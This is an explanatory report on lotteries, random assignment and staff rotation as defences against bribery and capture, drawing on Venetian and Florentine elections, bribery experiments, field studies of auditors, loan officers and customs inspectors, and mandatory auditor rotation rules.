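The table compares the Venetian procedure with two simpler ones, using Mowbray and Gollmann's formula for a large electorate. The second column covers a vote in which everybody takes part and the majority wins, and the third covers a lottery in which everybody writes down a name and an official draws one slip.

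| Share of electors the briber controls | Chance of winning a majority vote | Chance of winning with one drawn slip | Chance of winning under the Venetian procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 19% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 33% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 67% |

A majority vote is therefore safest against a briber who controls less than half of the electors, but it gives no protection against one who controls more. Drawing a single slip always leaves the honest side some chance of winning, but it also gives even a small group of corrupt electors a real chance. The Venetian procedure falls between the two. The best choice depends on whether an organisation fears a few corrupt people or a corrupt majority more.

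Much of the complexity adds almost nothing to this protection. Mowbray and Gollmann designed a seven-stage version in which groups of nine and 45 alternate, and a faction of any size has the same chance of winning as in the original, to within a tenth of a percentage point. They suspect that the extra stages were "security theatre", the security writer Bruce Schneier's term for public actions that make people feel safer without making them so. They think the long shared ritual was still useful because it let the nobles show each other that they took the choice seriously and would obey the winner, at a time when feuds between noble factions had ruined other Italian cities. This is a hypothesis about motives, which can't be tested mathematically. The Venetians drew 30 people first and then nine, possibly because 30 balls are much easier to mix in an urn than 480.

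The Venetians repaired their procedure several times. An earlier version had 40 final electors, who tied in 1229, so the city added one more. At first a nobleman drew the lots, but from 1328 a boy did it, presumably because the nobleman might cheat. On election day, the youngest member of the inner council prayed at St Mark's and then chose the first boy he saw. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right spot. They suggest choosing the meeting place at the last minute.

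The voting was another weakness. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an outsider, got 17 approvals in the ninth ballot of the final 41 electors and then 26 in the tenth. His supporters had allegedly backed a candidate nobody wanted, to push other electors towards Foscari, and then suddenly switched to him. He stayed in office for 34 years, longer than any other doge. The Venetians later changed the rules so that electors voted on all candidates at the same time, which removed the reason for this trick.

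Before Venice introduced the ten-stage procedure in 1268, seven of 43 doges came from the same family as their predecessor, compared with two of 75 afterwards. Mowbray and Gollmann trace most of this change to an earlier reform. In the mid-eleventh century Venice stopped doges from appointing a co-regent, who was in effect their chosen successor, and no doge came from his predecessor's family between then and 1268. The ten-stage procedure may have helped to prevent a return to family rule.

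The lottery also did not help people outside the Great Council. In 1297 Venice made it much harder for new families to gain the right to sit there. Of the 75 doges elected under the procedure, 70 came from families that already had a seat that year.

### The bags of names in Florence

The Florentines regularly revised their list of eligible people, which gave anyone who wanted to control the lottery an opportunity to do so. From 1328 they filled their three highest executive offices by drawing names from bags. *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Neighbourhoods and guilds proposed names, and a commission of current officials and 80 other prominent citizens, which normally met every five years, voted on each one. The approved names stayed in the bags until a notary drew them.

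Terms lasted only two to four months. A man had to wait a year before returning to the same office, and his relatives had to wait eight months before holding office. The notary also rejected anyone who had died, left the city or fallen behind on taxes, or who was under the minimum age. Between 1393 and 1479, the notaries made 34,546 draws to fill 10,375 terms.

Stealing or swapping names would have been difficult. According to Brown University Library's *Brief Historical Overview*, officials kept the bags locked in the sacristy of Santa Croce and opened them in front of the city's leaders. Some of the leather bags from a 1431 draw survive, and *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) shows them with the name slips still rolled up and tied. One slip names a 19-year-old, although nobody under 30 could take office. Fathers often put their sons' names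 forward early.

The groups in power learned to control which names went into the bags. As early as the 1340s they sometimes used officials called *accoppiatori* to preselect candidates. From about 1387, half of the priors (the members of the main executive) from the major guilds came from a separate small bag, the *borsellino*, reserved for men the government considered loyal. In the records, the notary rejected fewer names from the small bag than from the ordinary one before he found somebody eligible, which suggests that officials had checked the names beforehand.

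The Medici, a banking family, inherited these methods. In 1433 a government drawn by lot, which included allies of the rival Albizzi family, banished Cosimo de' Medici. A year later, a newly drawn government that included his supporters called him back and exiled the leader of the Albizzi. Cosimo's supporters then held a new review of eligible citizens and made new bags. For the next 60 years the Medici seldom held office themselves. They kept the draws but relied heavily, though not every year, on *accoppiatori* to control who could win. The names for one draw in October 1434 are missing from the official register, which may mean that somebody filled the posts by hand. But the register has the same gap for two draws before Cosimo's return, so the practice was probably not new.

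Belloc and colleagues checked whether some families' names came up more often than others. Among families of known political loyalty, only three came up unusually often from 1393 to 1426, one from the Medici faction and two from their opponents. In both 1427 to 1456 and 1457 to 1479, every such family that came up unusually often belonged to the Medici faction. In the second of these periods, every such family that came up unusually rarely belonged to their opponents.

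Counting the families that held office would not have revealed the Medici's influence. Offices were no more concentrated among families under the Medici than before, and if anything slightly less. Between 1427 and 1456, 145 families that had held no seats since 1393 received about a fifth of the seats. Many of them were rich taxpayers who had wanted a share in government, and the Medici won their support by letting them in. A manager who controls entry to the firm's pool of approvers could win support in the same way. To detect this, the firm would have to compare the people who entered the pool with those left out, and check whose requests the new approvers favoured.

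Belloc and colleagues find signs that the Medici faction profited. Before the Medici took over, the city paid lenders about the same interest whatever their loyalties, but afterwards it paid members of the faction more. An additional term in office was associated with a wealth ranking about one percentile higher in 1427 and about four and a half percentiles higher in 1480.

These comparisons are limited because the list of loyalties covers only the most important families and dates from 1426, so it misses anyone who changed sides later. The same years brought expensive wars, a fiscal crisis and a new register of everyone's wealth, which led the notary to reject more people for unpaid taxes. Belloc and colleagues can't rule out that officials used some of these rejections to exclude opponents, which would be a second way to control a lottery without tampering with the draw.

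The Florentines expelled the Medici in 1494 and set up a council of more than 3,000 members. The following year, the council suspended the lottery instead of refilling the bags with new names, and had electors choose the officials. The electors could not hold office themselves.

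## Laboratory experiments on bribery, rotation and leaders chosen by lot

A laboratory experiment can change one rule and keep the others the same, which historians of Athens or Florence cannot do. In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular staff rotation in posts exposed to corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested whether this would work by having students play a bribery game. Field data would have been of little use, because bribes are hard to count and offices tend to adopt such measures after a scandal, when everyone is more careful anyway.

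### Abbink's bribery game

Each round pairs a firm with an official. They earn talers, which the experimenter later exchanges for cash.

1. The firm decides whether to offer the official a bribe of 1 to 9 talers. Making an offer costs it 2 talers, even if she refuses.
2. The official accepts or refuses. If she accepts, the firm pays the bribe and she receives three times the amount.
3. Each accepted bribe carries a 0.3% risk of discovery. If that happens, both players lose everything they have earned in the game and drop out.
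4. The official chooses between X and Y. X gives each of them 36 talers. Y gives the firm 56 and the official 30, and takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

Y therefore costs the other players 48 talers, which is more than the pair can gain from it. Suppose the firm offers 6 talers, and the official accepts and chooses Y. Both end the round with 48, 12 more than without the bribe. But if she takes the money and chooses X, she ends with 54 and the firm with 28. If they never meet again, a selfish official will always do this, so the firm has no reason to pay.

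In one condition, 36 students kept the same partner for 30 rounds. In the other, a computer matched 54 students with a new partner at random every round, and nobody could tell whom they were facing.

| | Fixed pairs | New pairs every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds in which the official chose Y | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per person per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

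Rotation cut the average bribe offered by 44% and harmful decisions by 67%. Harmful decisions fell more than offers did because officials who were offered a bribe were also less likely to make the harmful decision in return. Officials refused bribes about equally often with and without rotation.

Bribery was common in the fixed pairs, and even under rotation firms offered bribes in about a third of the rounds. Purely selfish players should not have bribed in either condition, because everyone knew that round 30 was the last. Some people evidently return favours to strangers. Abbink gives the real example of cities that have bribed members of the International Olympic Committee to win the Games, although the two sides deal with each other only once.

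Firms' experience with one official also affected what they offered the next. Under rotation, a firm offered on average 1.2 talers more after an official had chosen Y than after one had chosen X, even though it couldn't reward the same person. In the fixed pairs the difference was 3.4 talers. A supplier who has won over one approver may similarly be more willing to try the same with her successor.

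The data on fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment, which weakens the comparison. Abbink used the same software and almost identical instructions, but he did not randomly assign students to the two conditions.

### Whether rotation changes the briber or the official

Results from later experiments differ on whose behaviour rotation changes. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) reports bribery experiments in both countries. Chinese and German officials were more likely to keep a bribe and do nothing for it when they faced strangers. The German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, but the Chinese firms did not cut theirs significantly. Bühren discusses social norms such as trust and reciprocity as a possible reason.

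In both of these experiments, the official could take a bribe without returning the favour. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, instead studied officials who had committed to returning it, so a firm whose bribe was accepted did not have to trust the official. With this commitment in place, rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

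| Experiment | Bribers under rotation | Officials under rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink | Offered less | Accepted as readily, but returned the favour less often |
| Bühren, German students | Offered bribes less often, and smaller ones | Returned the favour less often |
| Bühren, Chinese students | No significant change | Returned the favour less often |
| Fišar and colleagues | Offered bribes as often | Accepted less often |

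Fišar and colleagues found that rotation had an effect even on officials who were bound to deliver. The formal models would not predict this, because in them rotation works only by weakening trust. One possible explanation is that an official in a fixed pair who refuses a bribe also risks losing later ones, while a rotating official gives up only the one on offer.

Oddly, the firms kept offering bribes even though officials rarely accepted them. Fišar and colleagues find this consistent with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose what pays best but sometimes make mistakes, and make costly mistakes less often. In this model, firms will keep making offers that seldom succeed if a refusal costs them little.

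A company that rotates its approvers could therefore wrongly conclude that rotation has failed if it counts how often suppliers offer them bribes, even though fewer bad contracts are getting through. The company also has to keep watching for bribery, because a supplier who loses little by asking can try each new approver until one accepts. Under the Chinese pattern, suppliers would keep paying and approvers would take the money without doing the favour, so the company would be protected from bad contracts but still have dishonest approvers.

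Giving the decision to several people may help less than calculations about panels imply. In those calculations, each member is already either honest or compromised before the panel meets. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared individuals with groups in China and Germany and found that groups were more corrupt, both as bribers and as officials. If people are more willing to take a bribe in a group, a panel of three could be worse than one approver.

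### Auditors who change clients

An approver can fail without being bribed, by trusting a familiar person too much. Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015), in *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers*, tested whether rotation prevents this. They paired students as auditors and managers, using neutral names for the roles so that nobody would guess the purpose. The manager chose aggressive or conservative reporting and could make true or false claims about that choice. The auditor then chose a cheap, low-effort audit or a costly, thorough one. The low-effort audit was the auditor's best choice if the reporting was conservative and the worst if it was aggressive. Aggressive reporting paid the manager best against a low-effort audit and worst against a thorough one.

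According to Accounting & Compliance Alert's *Academic Report Questions Benefits of Auditor Term Limits* (2015), 226 students played 20 rounds, and half of them changed partners. Half of the auditors had to judge how likely the manager was to be honest, and the other half how likely he was to be dishonest. The two questions sound equivalent, but they reversed the effect of rotation. Posner (2015) relays the percentages:

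| Question put to the auditor | Partners | Low-effort audits | Aggressive report met by a low-effort audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the manager honest? | Same | 64% | 33% |
| Is the manager honest? | Changing | 53% | 23% |
| Is the manager dishonest? | Same | 54% | 25% |
| Is the manager dishonest? | Changing | 64% | 38% |

In *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality*, a summary for the International Federation of Accountants, Bowlin and colleagues attribute the effects of rotation to confidence. An auditor who knows a manager well finds more support than a newcomer would for whichever possibility she is considering. If she is asking whether he is honest, she thinks of reasons to trust him, and if she is asking whether he is dishonest, she thinks of reasons to suspect him. Rotation therefore makes auditors less trusting when they ask about honesty and less suspicious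 when they ask about dishonesty.

The second and third rows of the table show that asking a long-serving auditor about dishonesty worked about as well as replacing her, and Bowlin and colleagues suggest that asking may be cheaper. A company could try this by changing its approval form from "Confirm that this contract is in order" to "List what could be wrong with this contract". The experiment suggests that the company could lose the benefit if it also rotated its approvers. The percentages above predate a one-page correction to the paper (Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, 2024).

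An earlier experiment, *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements* (Dopuch, King and Schwartz, 2001), was more favourable to rotation. It compared four sets of rules: no requirement, a duty to keep the auditor, a duty to change auditors, and both duties together. Auditors were less willing to bias their reports in management's favour under the two sets that required a change. The two findings are compatible, because Dopuch and colleagues measured whether auditors sided with management, and Bowlin and colleagues how thoroughly they investigated. A rotating approver might be both harder to win over and less thorough.

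### Leaders chosen by quiz, by lot or by both

From 1718 the University of Basel chose its professors partly by lot, to stop powerful families from deciding appointments. The electors shortlisted at most three qualified candidates and then drew one at random. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested whether people chosen this way behave better in their posts. They expected that winning an open competition would encourage overconfident people to abuse their power, and that knowing luck had played a part would restrain them.

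They divided 864 students in Zurich into groups of six, and everyone took a general-knowledge quiz with 30 questions. In a third of the groups the best scorer became leader. In another third the computer drew the leader from the top three scorers, and in the rest it drew from all six members. The leader then chose one of four ways to divide money within the group:

| Leader receives | Each of the five others receives | Group total |
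|---|---|---|
| 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| 270 | 130 | 920 |
| 370 | 10 | 420 |

Berger and colleagues counted the last two choices as selfish. They called leaders overconfident if they had overestimated their own quiz scores.

| How the leader got the post | Average correct answers | Selfish choices, overconfident leaders | Selfish choices, other leaders | Selfish choices, all leaders |
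|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 15.5 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among the top three | 12.1 | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lot among all six | 11.8 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that mixing competition with a lottery reduces hubris, and the difference is large among overconfident leaders. To check whether the quiz winners were just taking what people thought they had earned, the researchers described the selection methods and average scores to another 168 students. Few of these students considered a selfish split appropriate under any method.

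But the total in the last column hardly differs, because selfish choices were less common among overconfident leaders after a partial lottery and more common among the others. Berger and colleagues call the result for the other leaders inconclusive and leave it to future research, since they define hubris as affecting only the overconfident. However, an organisation that fills a post by lot will get leaders of both kinds, and it usually can't tell them apart beforehand.

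The result for overconfident leaders is also less certain because the students estimated their scores after learning whether they had become leader. A student who learns that he came first in the quiz will probably raise his estimate, while one who won a draw learns less about how he did. The overconfident leaders in the three conditions may therefore be different kinds of people, so the selection method may not be the only reason they behaved differently.

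Leaders chosen by the partial lottery also answered about three and a half fewer questions correctly than the quiz winners. This didn't harm the groups, since the leader's only task was to divide money. In a company, an approver who is worse at reading contracts would let more bad ones through, and this experiment can't show whether more modest behaviour would make up for that.

### What the games leave out

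Nearly all the players in these experiments were students playing for small sums. Abbink's players earned about 18 euros on average for an hour and a half, and the harshest penalty was losing that money. An approver who takes a bribe risks her career, but a supplier may offer her far more than a student could win. Abbink also left bribery out of his instructions, which referred only to "Player 1", "Player 2" and a choice between X and Y. An approver may refuse a bribe simply because she knows it is one. It is hard to say whether these differences make rotation look more or less effective than it would be in a workplace.

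Abbink's game clearly favours rotation because it leaves out expertise. An official in round 30 is no better at choosing between X and Y than one in round 1, so replacing her loses nothing. Abbink says that his data do not measure the costs of rotation, which include time for newcomers to settle in, training, and possibly higher pay for staff who must be able to do several jobs.

His rotation was also much more frequent than any employer could manage. The firms met a randomly chosen official every round, whereas a supplier that invoices weekly would deal with the same approver about a hundred times in a two-year term, which is closer to a fixed pair.

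Finally, Abbink's players sat in separate cubicles and could not talk, so a firm that had found a corrupt official could not ask her to recommend a colleague. The game also had no middlemen, who can undermine rotation in the formal models. In an office, an approver who moves from contracts to payments can introduce the supplier to her successor. An experimenter could test how much this matters by adding a player who does not rotate and can vouch for firms and officials to each other.

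## Field studies of inspectors, loan officers and customs officers

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an outside audit of their emissions every year. They normally choose and pay the auditors themselves, so an honest auditor can lose a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested a different arrangement.

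### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under the old system, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each of its teams could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and anyone who filed a false report could lose their certification. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

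The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues left about half of them under the old system and moved the rest, chosen by lot, to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
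4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also took readings at some of the plants under the old system. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

The change is easy to see in the readings for dust from boiler chimneys. An auditor who wants to please a plant without attracting attention will report a figure slightly below the limit. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

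| Who took the reading | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Independent engineers | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many readings in this range, so some false reporting continued.

Pollution at the plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

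The results can't be attributed to random assignment alone, because pay and re-checking changed at the same time and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor assigned by lot but paid 24,000 rupees still can't afford to take the measurements, and a plant can still bribe him if nobody checks his work. Re-checking alone would leave plants free to hire whoever had a reputation for leniency.

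Some evidence suggests that the other parts mattered. When accuracy pay began in the second year, auditors reported more pollution at plants under the new system, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system. Neither comparison was part of the randomised design, and there is no similar evidence for random assignment.

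Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The old three-year limit had evidently not stopped false reporting, although the experiment did not test the limit. A plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. A term limit for approvers would have the same weakness if the department requesting approval could pick the successor.

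Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the effect could fade after two years if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. They also suggest longer assignments for complex work, such as financial auditing, where learning a client's books takes time.

### A successor who reads the same files

In the bribery models, rotation works by separating two people who have come to trust each other. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) found a different mechanism at a multinational bank in Argentina, one that does not require corruption. The final version appeared in 2010, and its figures may differ from those in the 2008 draft.

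Each loan officer at the bank advised how much to lend to a business and then graded its risk every month, from 1 (safest) to 5. A bad grade therefore cast doubt on her own earlier advice. The bank recommended that no officer stay with the same borrower for more than three years, so officers could roughly predict when a colleague would take over.

Hertzberg and colleagues tested whether the grades were honest by comparing them with the grades other banks gave the same borrowers. During the first two years, the officers' grades became more optimistic and less informative. After allowing for the other banks' grades, the researchers found that borrowers graded 2 were no more likely to default than those graded 1 at the end of the second year, but 28 percentage points more likely at the end of the third, when a handover was close.

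The effects on officers' careers may explain this. An officer who downgraded a borrower in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer borrowers. If she kept quiet and her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. The successor could report bad news in her first six months without harming her own career. The first officer could have avoided the risk of exposure by reporting early, but in Hertzberg and colleagues' model she waits because the borrower might recover before anyone notices.

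Two checks support this explanation. Grades also improved in the third year when the officer ended up staying, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them. The bank's software produced a separate grade from accounts and repayment records, and that grade did not follow this pattern, so the borrowers probably had not changed.

This mechanism depends on a predictable handover, but in the formal models a known last day makes bribery more tempting. The two cases differ because the loan officers still had something to lose after they handed over a borrower. All but one stayed at the bank until the end of the seven-year sample. An approver who is about to retire has less reason to fear what her successor will find.

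The successor also needs evidence she can check. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found that rotation made lending worse at a state-owned Indian bank that also moved its loan officers after about three years. The officers lent to farmers who kept no accounts and paid no taxes, so they had to judge a borrower's honesty and connections for themselves. Each crop loan was due in a single payment after 12 months, so an officer who made a loan near the end of her posting knew that her successor would have to collect it.

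Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected posting were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. If such a loan failed, the bank could not tell whether the officer who made it had chosen the borrower badly or the successor had not tried hard enough to collect. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both officers made less effort. Loans made late in an expected posting also did worse when the officer unexpectedly stayed, so the loss of the officer's relationship with the farmer cannot fully explain the higher default rate.

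But as their departure approached, the officers lent less often to farmers who had defaulted before. A successor could find those defaults on file. The rotation rule thus made officers more careful about what a successor could check, although it made them less careful otherwise.

The firm's contracts approver recorded only the word "declined" in her log, so her successor has almost nothing to check. If approvers had to record their reasons and the documents they had read, a successor could spot a careless approval. The firm would also have to ask the successor to look for them, and let her report what she finds without blame.

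### Inspectors who are new to a site

Inspectors may become less observant at a site they know well. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported more violations than returning inspectors. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found that teams auditing working conditions at suppliers' factories reported fewer violations if one member had audited the factory before. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer, so replacing a familiar auditor with a beginner may not help.

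An inspector who records more faults is not necessarily doing a better job. A new inspector may notice a blocked fire exit that her predecessor had stopped seeing, or write up a cracked tile that he had sensibly ignored. Jin and Lee attribute the gap partly to fresh eyes and partly to differences in strictness, and a stricter inspector could be catching real hazards or just recording more trivial faults.

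To check an inspector's judgments, researchers need a measure that doesn't come from the inspector. In Gujarat they used engineers' readings, and in Argentina they used loan defaults. Hertzberg and colleagues found that the grades incoming and outgoing loan officers gave around a scheduled handover predicted default equally well, so the newcomers were not inventing bad news to make their predecessors look careless. A firm could similarly have a specialist re-examine a random sample of the requests that new and long-serving approvers had refused.

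In the United States, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule set by law. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks more often, and that state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading them. States with more lenient examiners tended to have more bank failures, which suggests that the federal examiners' extra criticism was at least partly justified. Because the two groups work for agencies with different incentives and resources, their disagreement shows that an examiner's employer matters but provides little evidence about how long one person should stay.

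The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has limited its resident inspectors, who work full time at a nuclear power plant, to seven years at one plant to protect their objectivity. A nuclear plant takes a long time to learn, which is presumably one reason the limit is so much longer than the three years at the two banks. Evaluators placed inside AI companies would face the same conflict between knowing a site well and keeping their distance from the people who work there.

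### How brokers chose their inspectors in Madagascar

Random assignment only works if nobody can interfere with it. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, working paper 2021, journal version 2023) studies Madagascar's main port, Toamasina, where about 16 inspectors check goods declared by a few dozen brokers, who file the paperwork for importers. Under the official rules, software sends each import declaration to the available inspector with the fewest waiting. Faster inspectors therefore handle more declarations, but the broker's identity should make no difference, so an inspector who handles 6% of all declarations should handle about 6% of each broker's.

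Chalendard and colleagues simulated this process thousands of times and looked for pairs of inspectors and brokers who met far more often than chance could explain. These pairs accounted for about 10% of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017.

The researchers examined what happened to these declarations, because frequent meetings do not prove corruption. The declarations carried higher taxes and showed more signs that the broker had understated the value of the goods, but the inspectors cleared them faster, reported fraud less often and raised the tax bill by less. Allowing for the number of earlier dealings between inspector and broker barely changed the results, which suggests that inspectors were not simply working faster with brokers they knew. Chalendard and colleagues never observed a bribe, but they infer that brokers paid IT staff or the port manager, who could reassign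 declarations, to get the inspector they wanted.

The port would have collected an estimated 3% more tax without the scheme. Two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses in a typical half-year. The most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because the scheme sent them the most valuable shipments. A manager who judged inspectors by the money they brought in would therefore have rewarded the most corrupt ones. Inspectors who had worked longer at the port were also more likely to take part, which is some support for limiting tenure as well as assigning cases at random.

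In November 2017 the customs service handed the assignment of inspectors to GasyNet, an outside company, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. Within months, customs IT staff found a way around the new system. They apparently switched off, for short periods, the trigger that sent declarations to GasyNet, and assigned those declarations themselves. They withheld 7.2% of declarations this way, and many went to the inspectors their brokers had favoured before. GasyNet discovered this by comparing its list of declarations with the list of those that had cleared customs.

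The firm could run both checks on its own approval queue. Suppose a supplier sends 60 requests in a year and the software assigns them at random among six approvers. Each approver should get about ten, and the chance that any given one gets 20 or more is about one in 800. With 200 such suppliers there are 1,200 supplier-approver pairs, so one or two would reach 20 by luck. The firm should treat such a pair as a reason to look at the approvals, not as proof of a bribe. It should also compare the actions its AI agents carried out with the requests that went through the random draw, because a request that skipped the draw will not show up in any count of who approved what.

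### When customs rotation fails

Many customs services also move officers between offices. In 2016, 13 of 20 countries told a G20 working group that they rotated customs staff. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by an anti-corruption research centre, found little field evidence that this works. Moldova's customs administration reported that after it replaced 80% of the staff in the city of Cahul, the office collected more revenue in one week than in the previous month. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one office, and the agency that ordered the rotation reported it.

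Rotation fails most clearly when the corrupt network extends beyond the office. In Serbia in the 1990s, smugglers' contacts adapted quickly when officers moved to new border crossings. In Shenzhen, China, several rounds of rotation did not stop bribery because the division copied practices already in use elsewhere. Moving the firm's contracts approver to payments would achieve little if the same supplier already had a contact there.

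The people who run a rotation can also sell its schedule or its most lucrative posts. A secretary in Mexico's customs administration sold a secret rotation schedule to criminal groups, who then knew which officers would be working where. In Benin, officers paid bribes to get lucrative posts and then took more bribes to recover the money. Officers who don't know where they will go next may try to collect as much in bribes as they can before they leave. U4 adds that superiors can use transfers to punish subordinates who refuse to take part in corruption.

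Rotation has drawbacks even when it is run honestly. For customs services, these include the expense of relocating officers. Respondents in one study thought the Namibian police's rotation policy was effective, but the force seldom used it because it was expensive. In El Salvador, poor planning left some rotated customs staff without the access they needed, which caused widespread delays.

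## Before-and-after studies of mandatory auditor rotation

A listed company must have an outside auditor check its accounts, but it usually chooses and pays the auditor itself. More than 60 countries have rules that force a change of auditor after a number of years, so compulsory rotation is probably more widespread in auditing than in any other profession.

### Changing the partner and changing the firm

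An audit firm puts one of its partners in charge of each client's audit. Under partner rotation, a colleague from the same firm takes over after a fixed number of years, while firm rotation requires the client to hire a different firm.

A new partner keeps most of the old team, its methods and its working papers, so little knowledge is lost. But any mistake she exposes is a colleague's and embarrasses her own firm. In 2010 the European Commission gave this as one reason to doubt that partner rotation was enough. A new firm doesn't have this reason to stay quiet about past mistakes, but it has to learn the client's business from the beginning.

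The United States has had partner rotation since 1978, initially every seven years and, since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, every five. In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, asked for views on adding firm rotation. It received 684 letters, most of them opposing it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the PCAOB dropped the idea.

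By contrast, a 2014 European Union regulation requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms. Most of its provisions have applied since June 2016, as Tysiac notes in *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU*. *Mandatory audit firm rotation* (2025), a literature review from the University of Pretoria, gives the limits. A firm can stay for up to ten years, or up to 20 if the company puts the audit out to public tender and up to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. It must then stay away for four years. The partner in charge must change at least every seven years.

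These limits still allow a company to keep the same auditor for 20 years if that auditor wins the tender. Two firms could also alternate at the same company indefinitely, because each firm's ten-year term is longer than the four years the other must stay away.

### What researchers measure

Researchers can't observe whether an auditor is willing to report what she finds, so they look for signs of it in the accounts. The most common sign is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit for which cash has not yet changed hands, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for. Researchers predict how large accruals should be from figures such as the company's sales and equipment, and call the difference abnormal. If a company reports accruals of 4 million euros and the prediction is 3 million, its managers may have inflated the profit by a million and the auditor knowingly allowed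 it, or the company may simply have given a large customer longer to pay.

| Other measures | What they may reveal | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to earlier accounts (restatements) | Errors the auditor missed | Somebody has to find the error, so two lenient auditors in a row may leave no trace |
| Inspection findings | Steps the auditor skipped | They depend on how strict the inspectors are |
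| Fees and hours | How much work the auditor did | A compliant auditor can work as long as an independent one |
| Delay before the audit report | Disputes or difficulties | A newcomer may be slow because she is still learning |
| How share prices respond to reported profit | Whether investors trust the accounts | Investors may be wrong |

Inspection findings have recently become harder to interpret. Results for the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have shown a surprisingly large improvement, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026). The firms may have become much better, or the PCAOB may have become more lenient under pressure from the agency that oversees it. Outsiders can only guess which, because the PCAOB's internal processes are not public.

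Most of these measures also fail to separate independence from skill. The same error stays in the accounts whether an inexperienced auditor misses a false invoice or a captured one ignores it. If rotation makes auditors more independent but less knowledgeable, the two effects may cancel out, and a study will find no change.

### Why long voluntary service is poor evidence

Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, reviewed 128 studies published between 2000 and 2022. She classed 43 as favourable to rotation, 41 as unfavourable, 33 as neutral and 11 as mixed. The split was about as even among the 92 studies mainly about audit quality, with 32 favourable, 29 unfavourable, 22 neutral and nine mixed.

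Such a count gives a small survey the same weight as a study of thousands of audits. It also combines two very different kinds of research. Of the 80 studies that dealt only with firm rotation, 52 came from countries that had never required it, including 26 from the United States. Many of these compared clients that had kept the same audit firm for a long time with clients that had recently changed firms. The American studies found that clients with longer-serving auditors had better accounts and less fraud, which seems to count against rotation.

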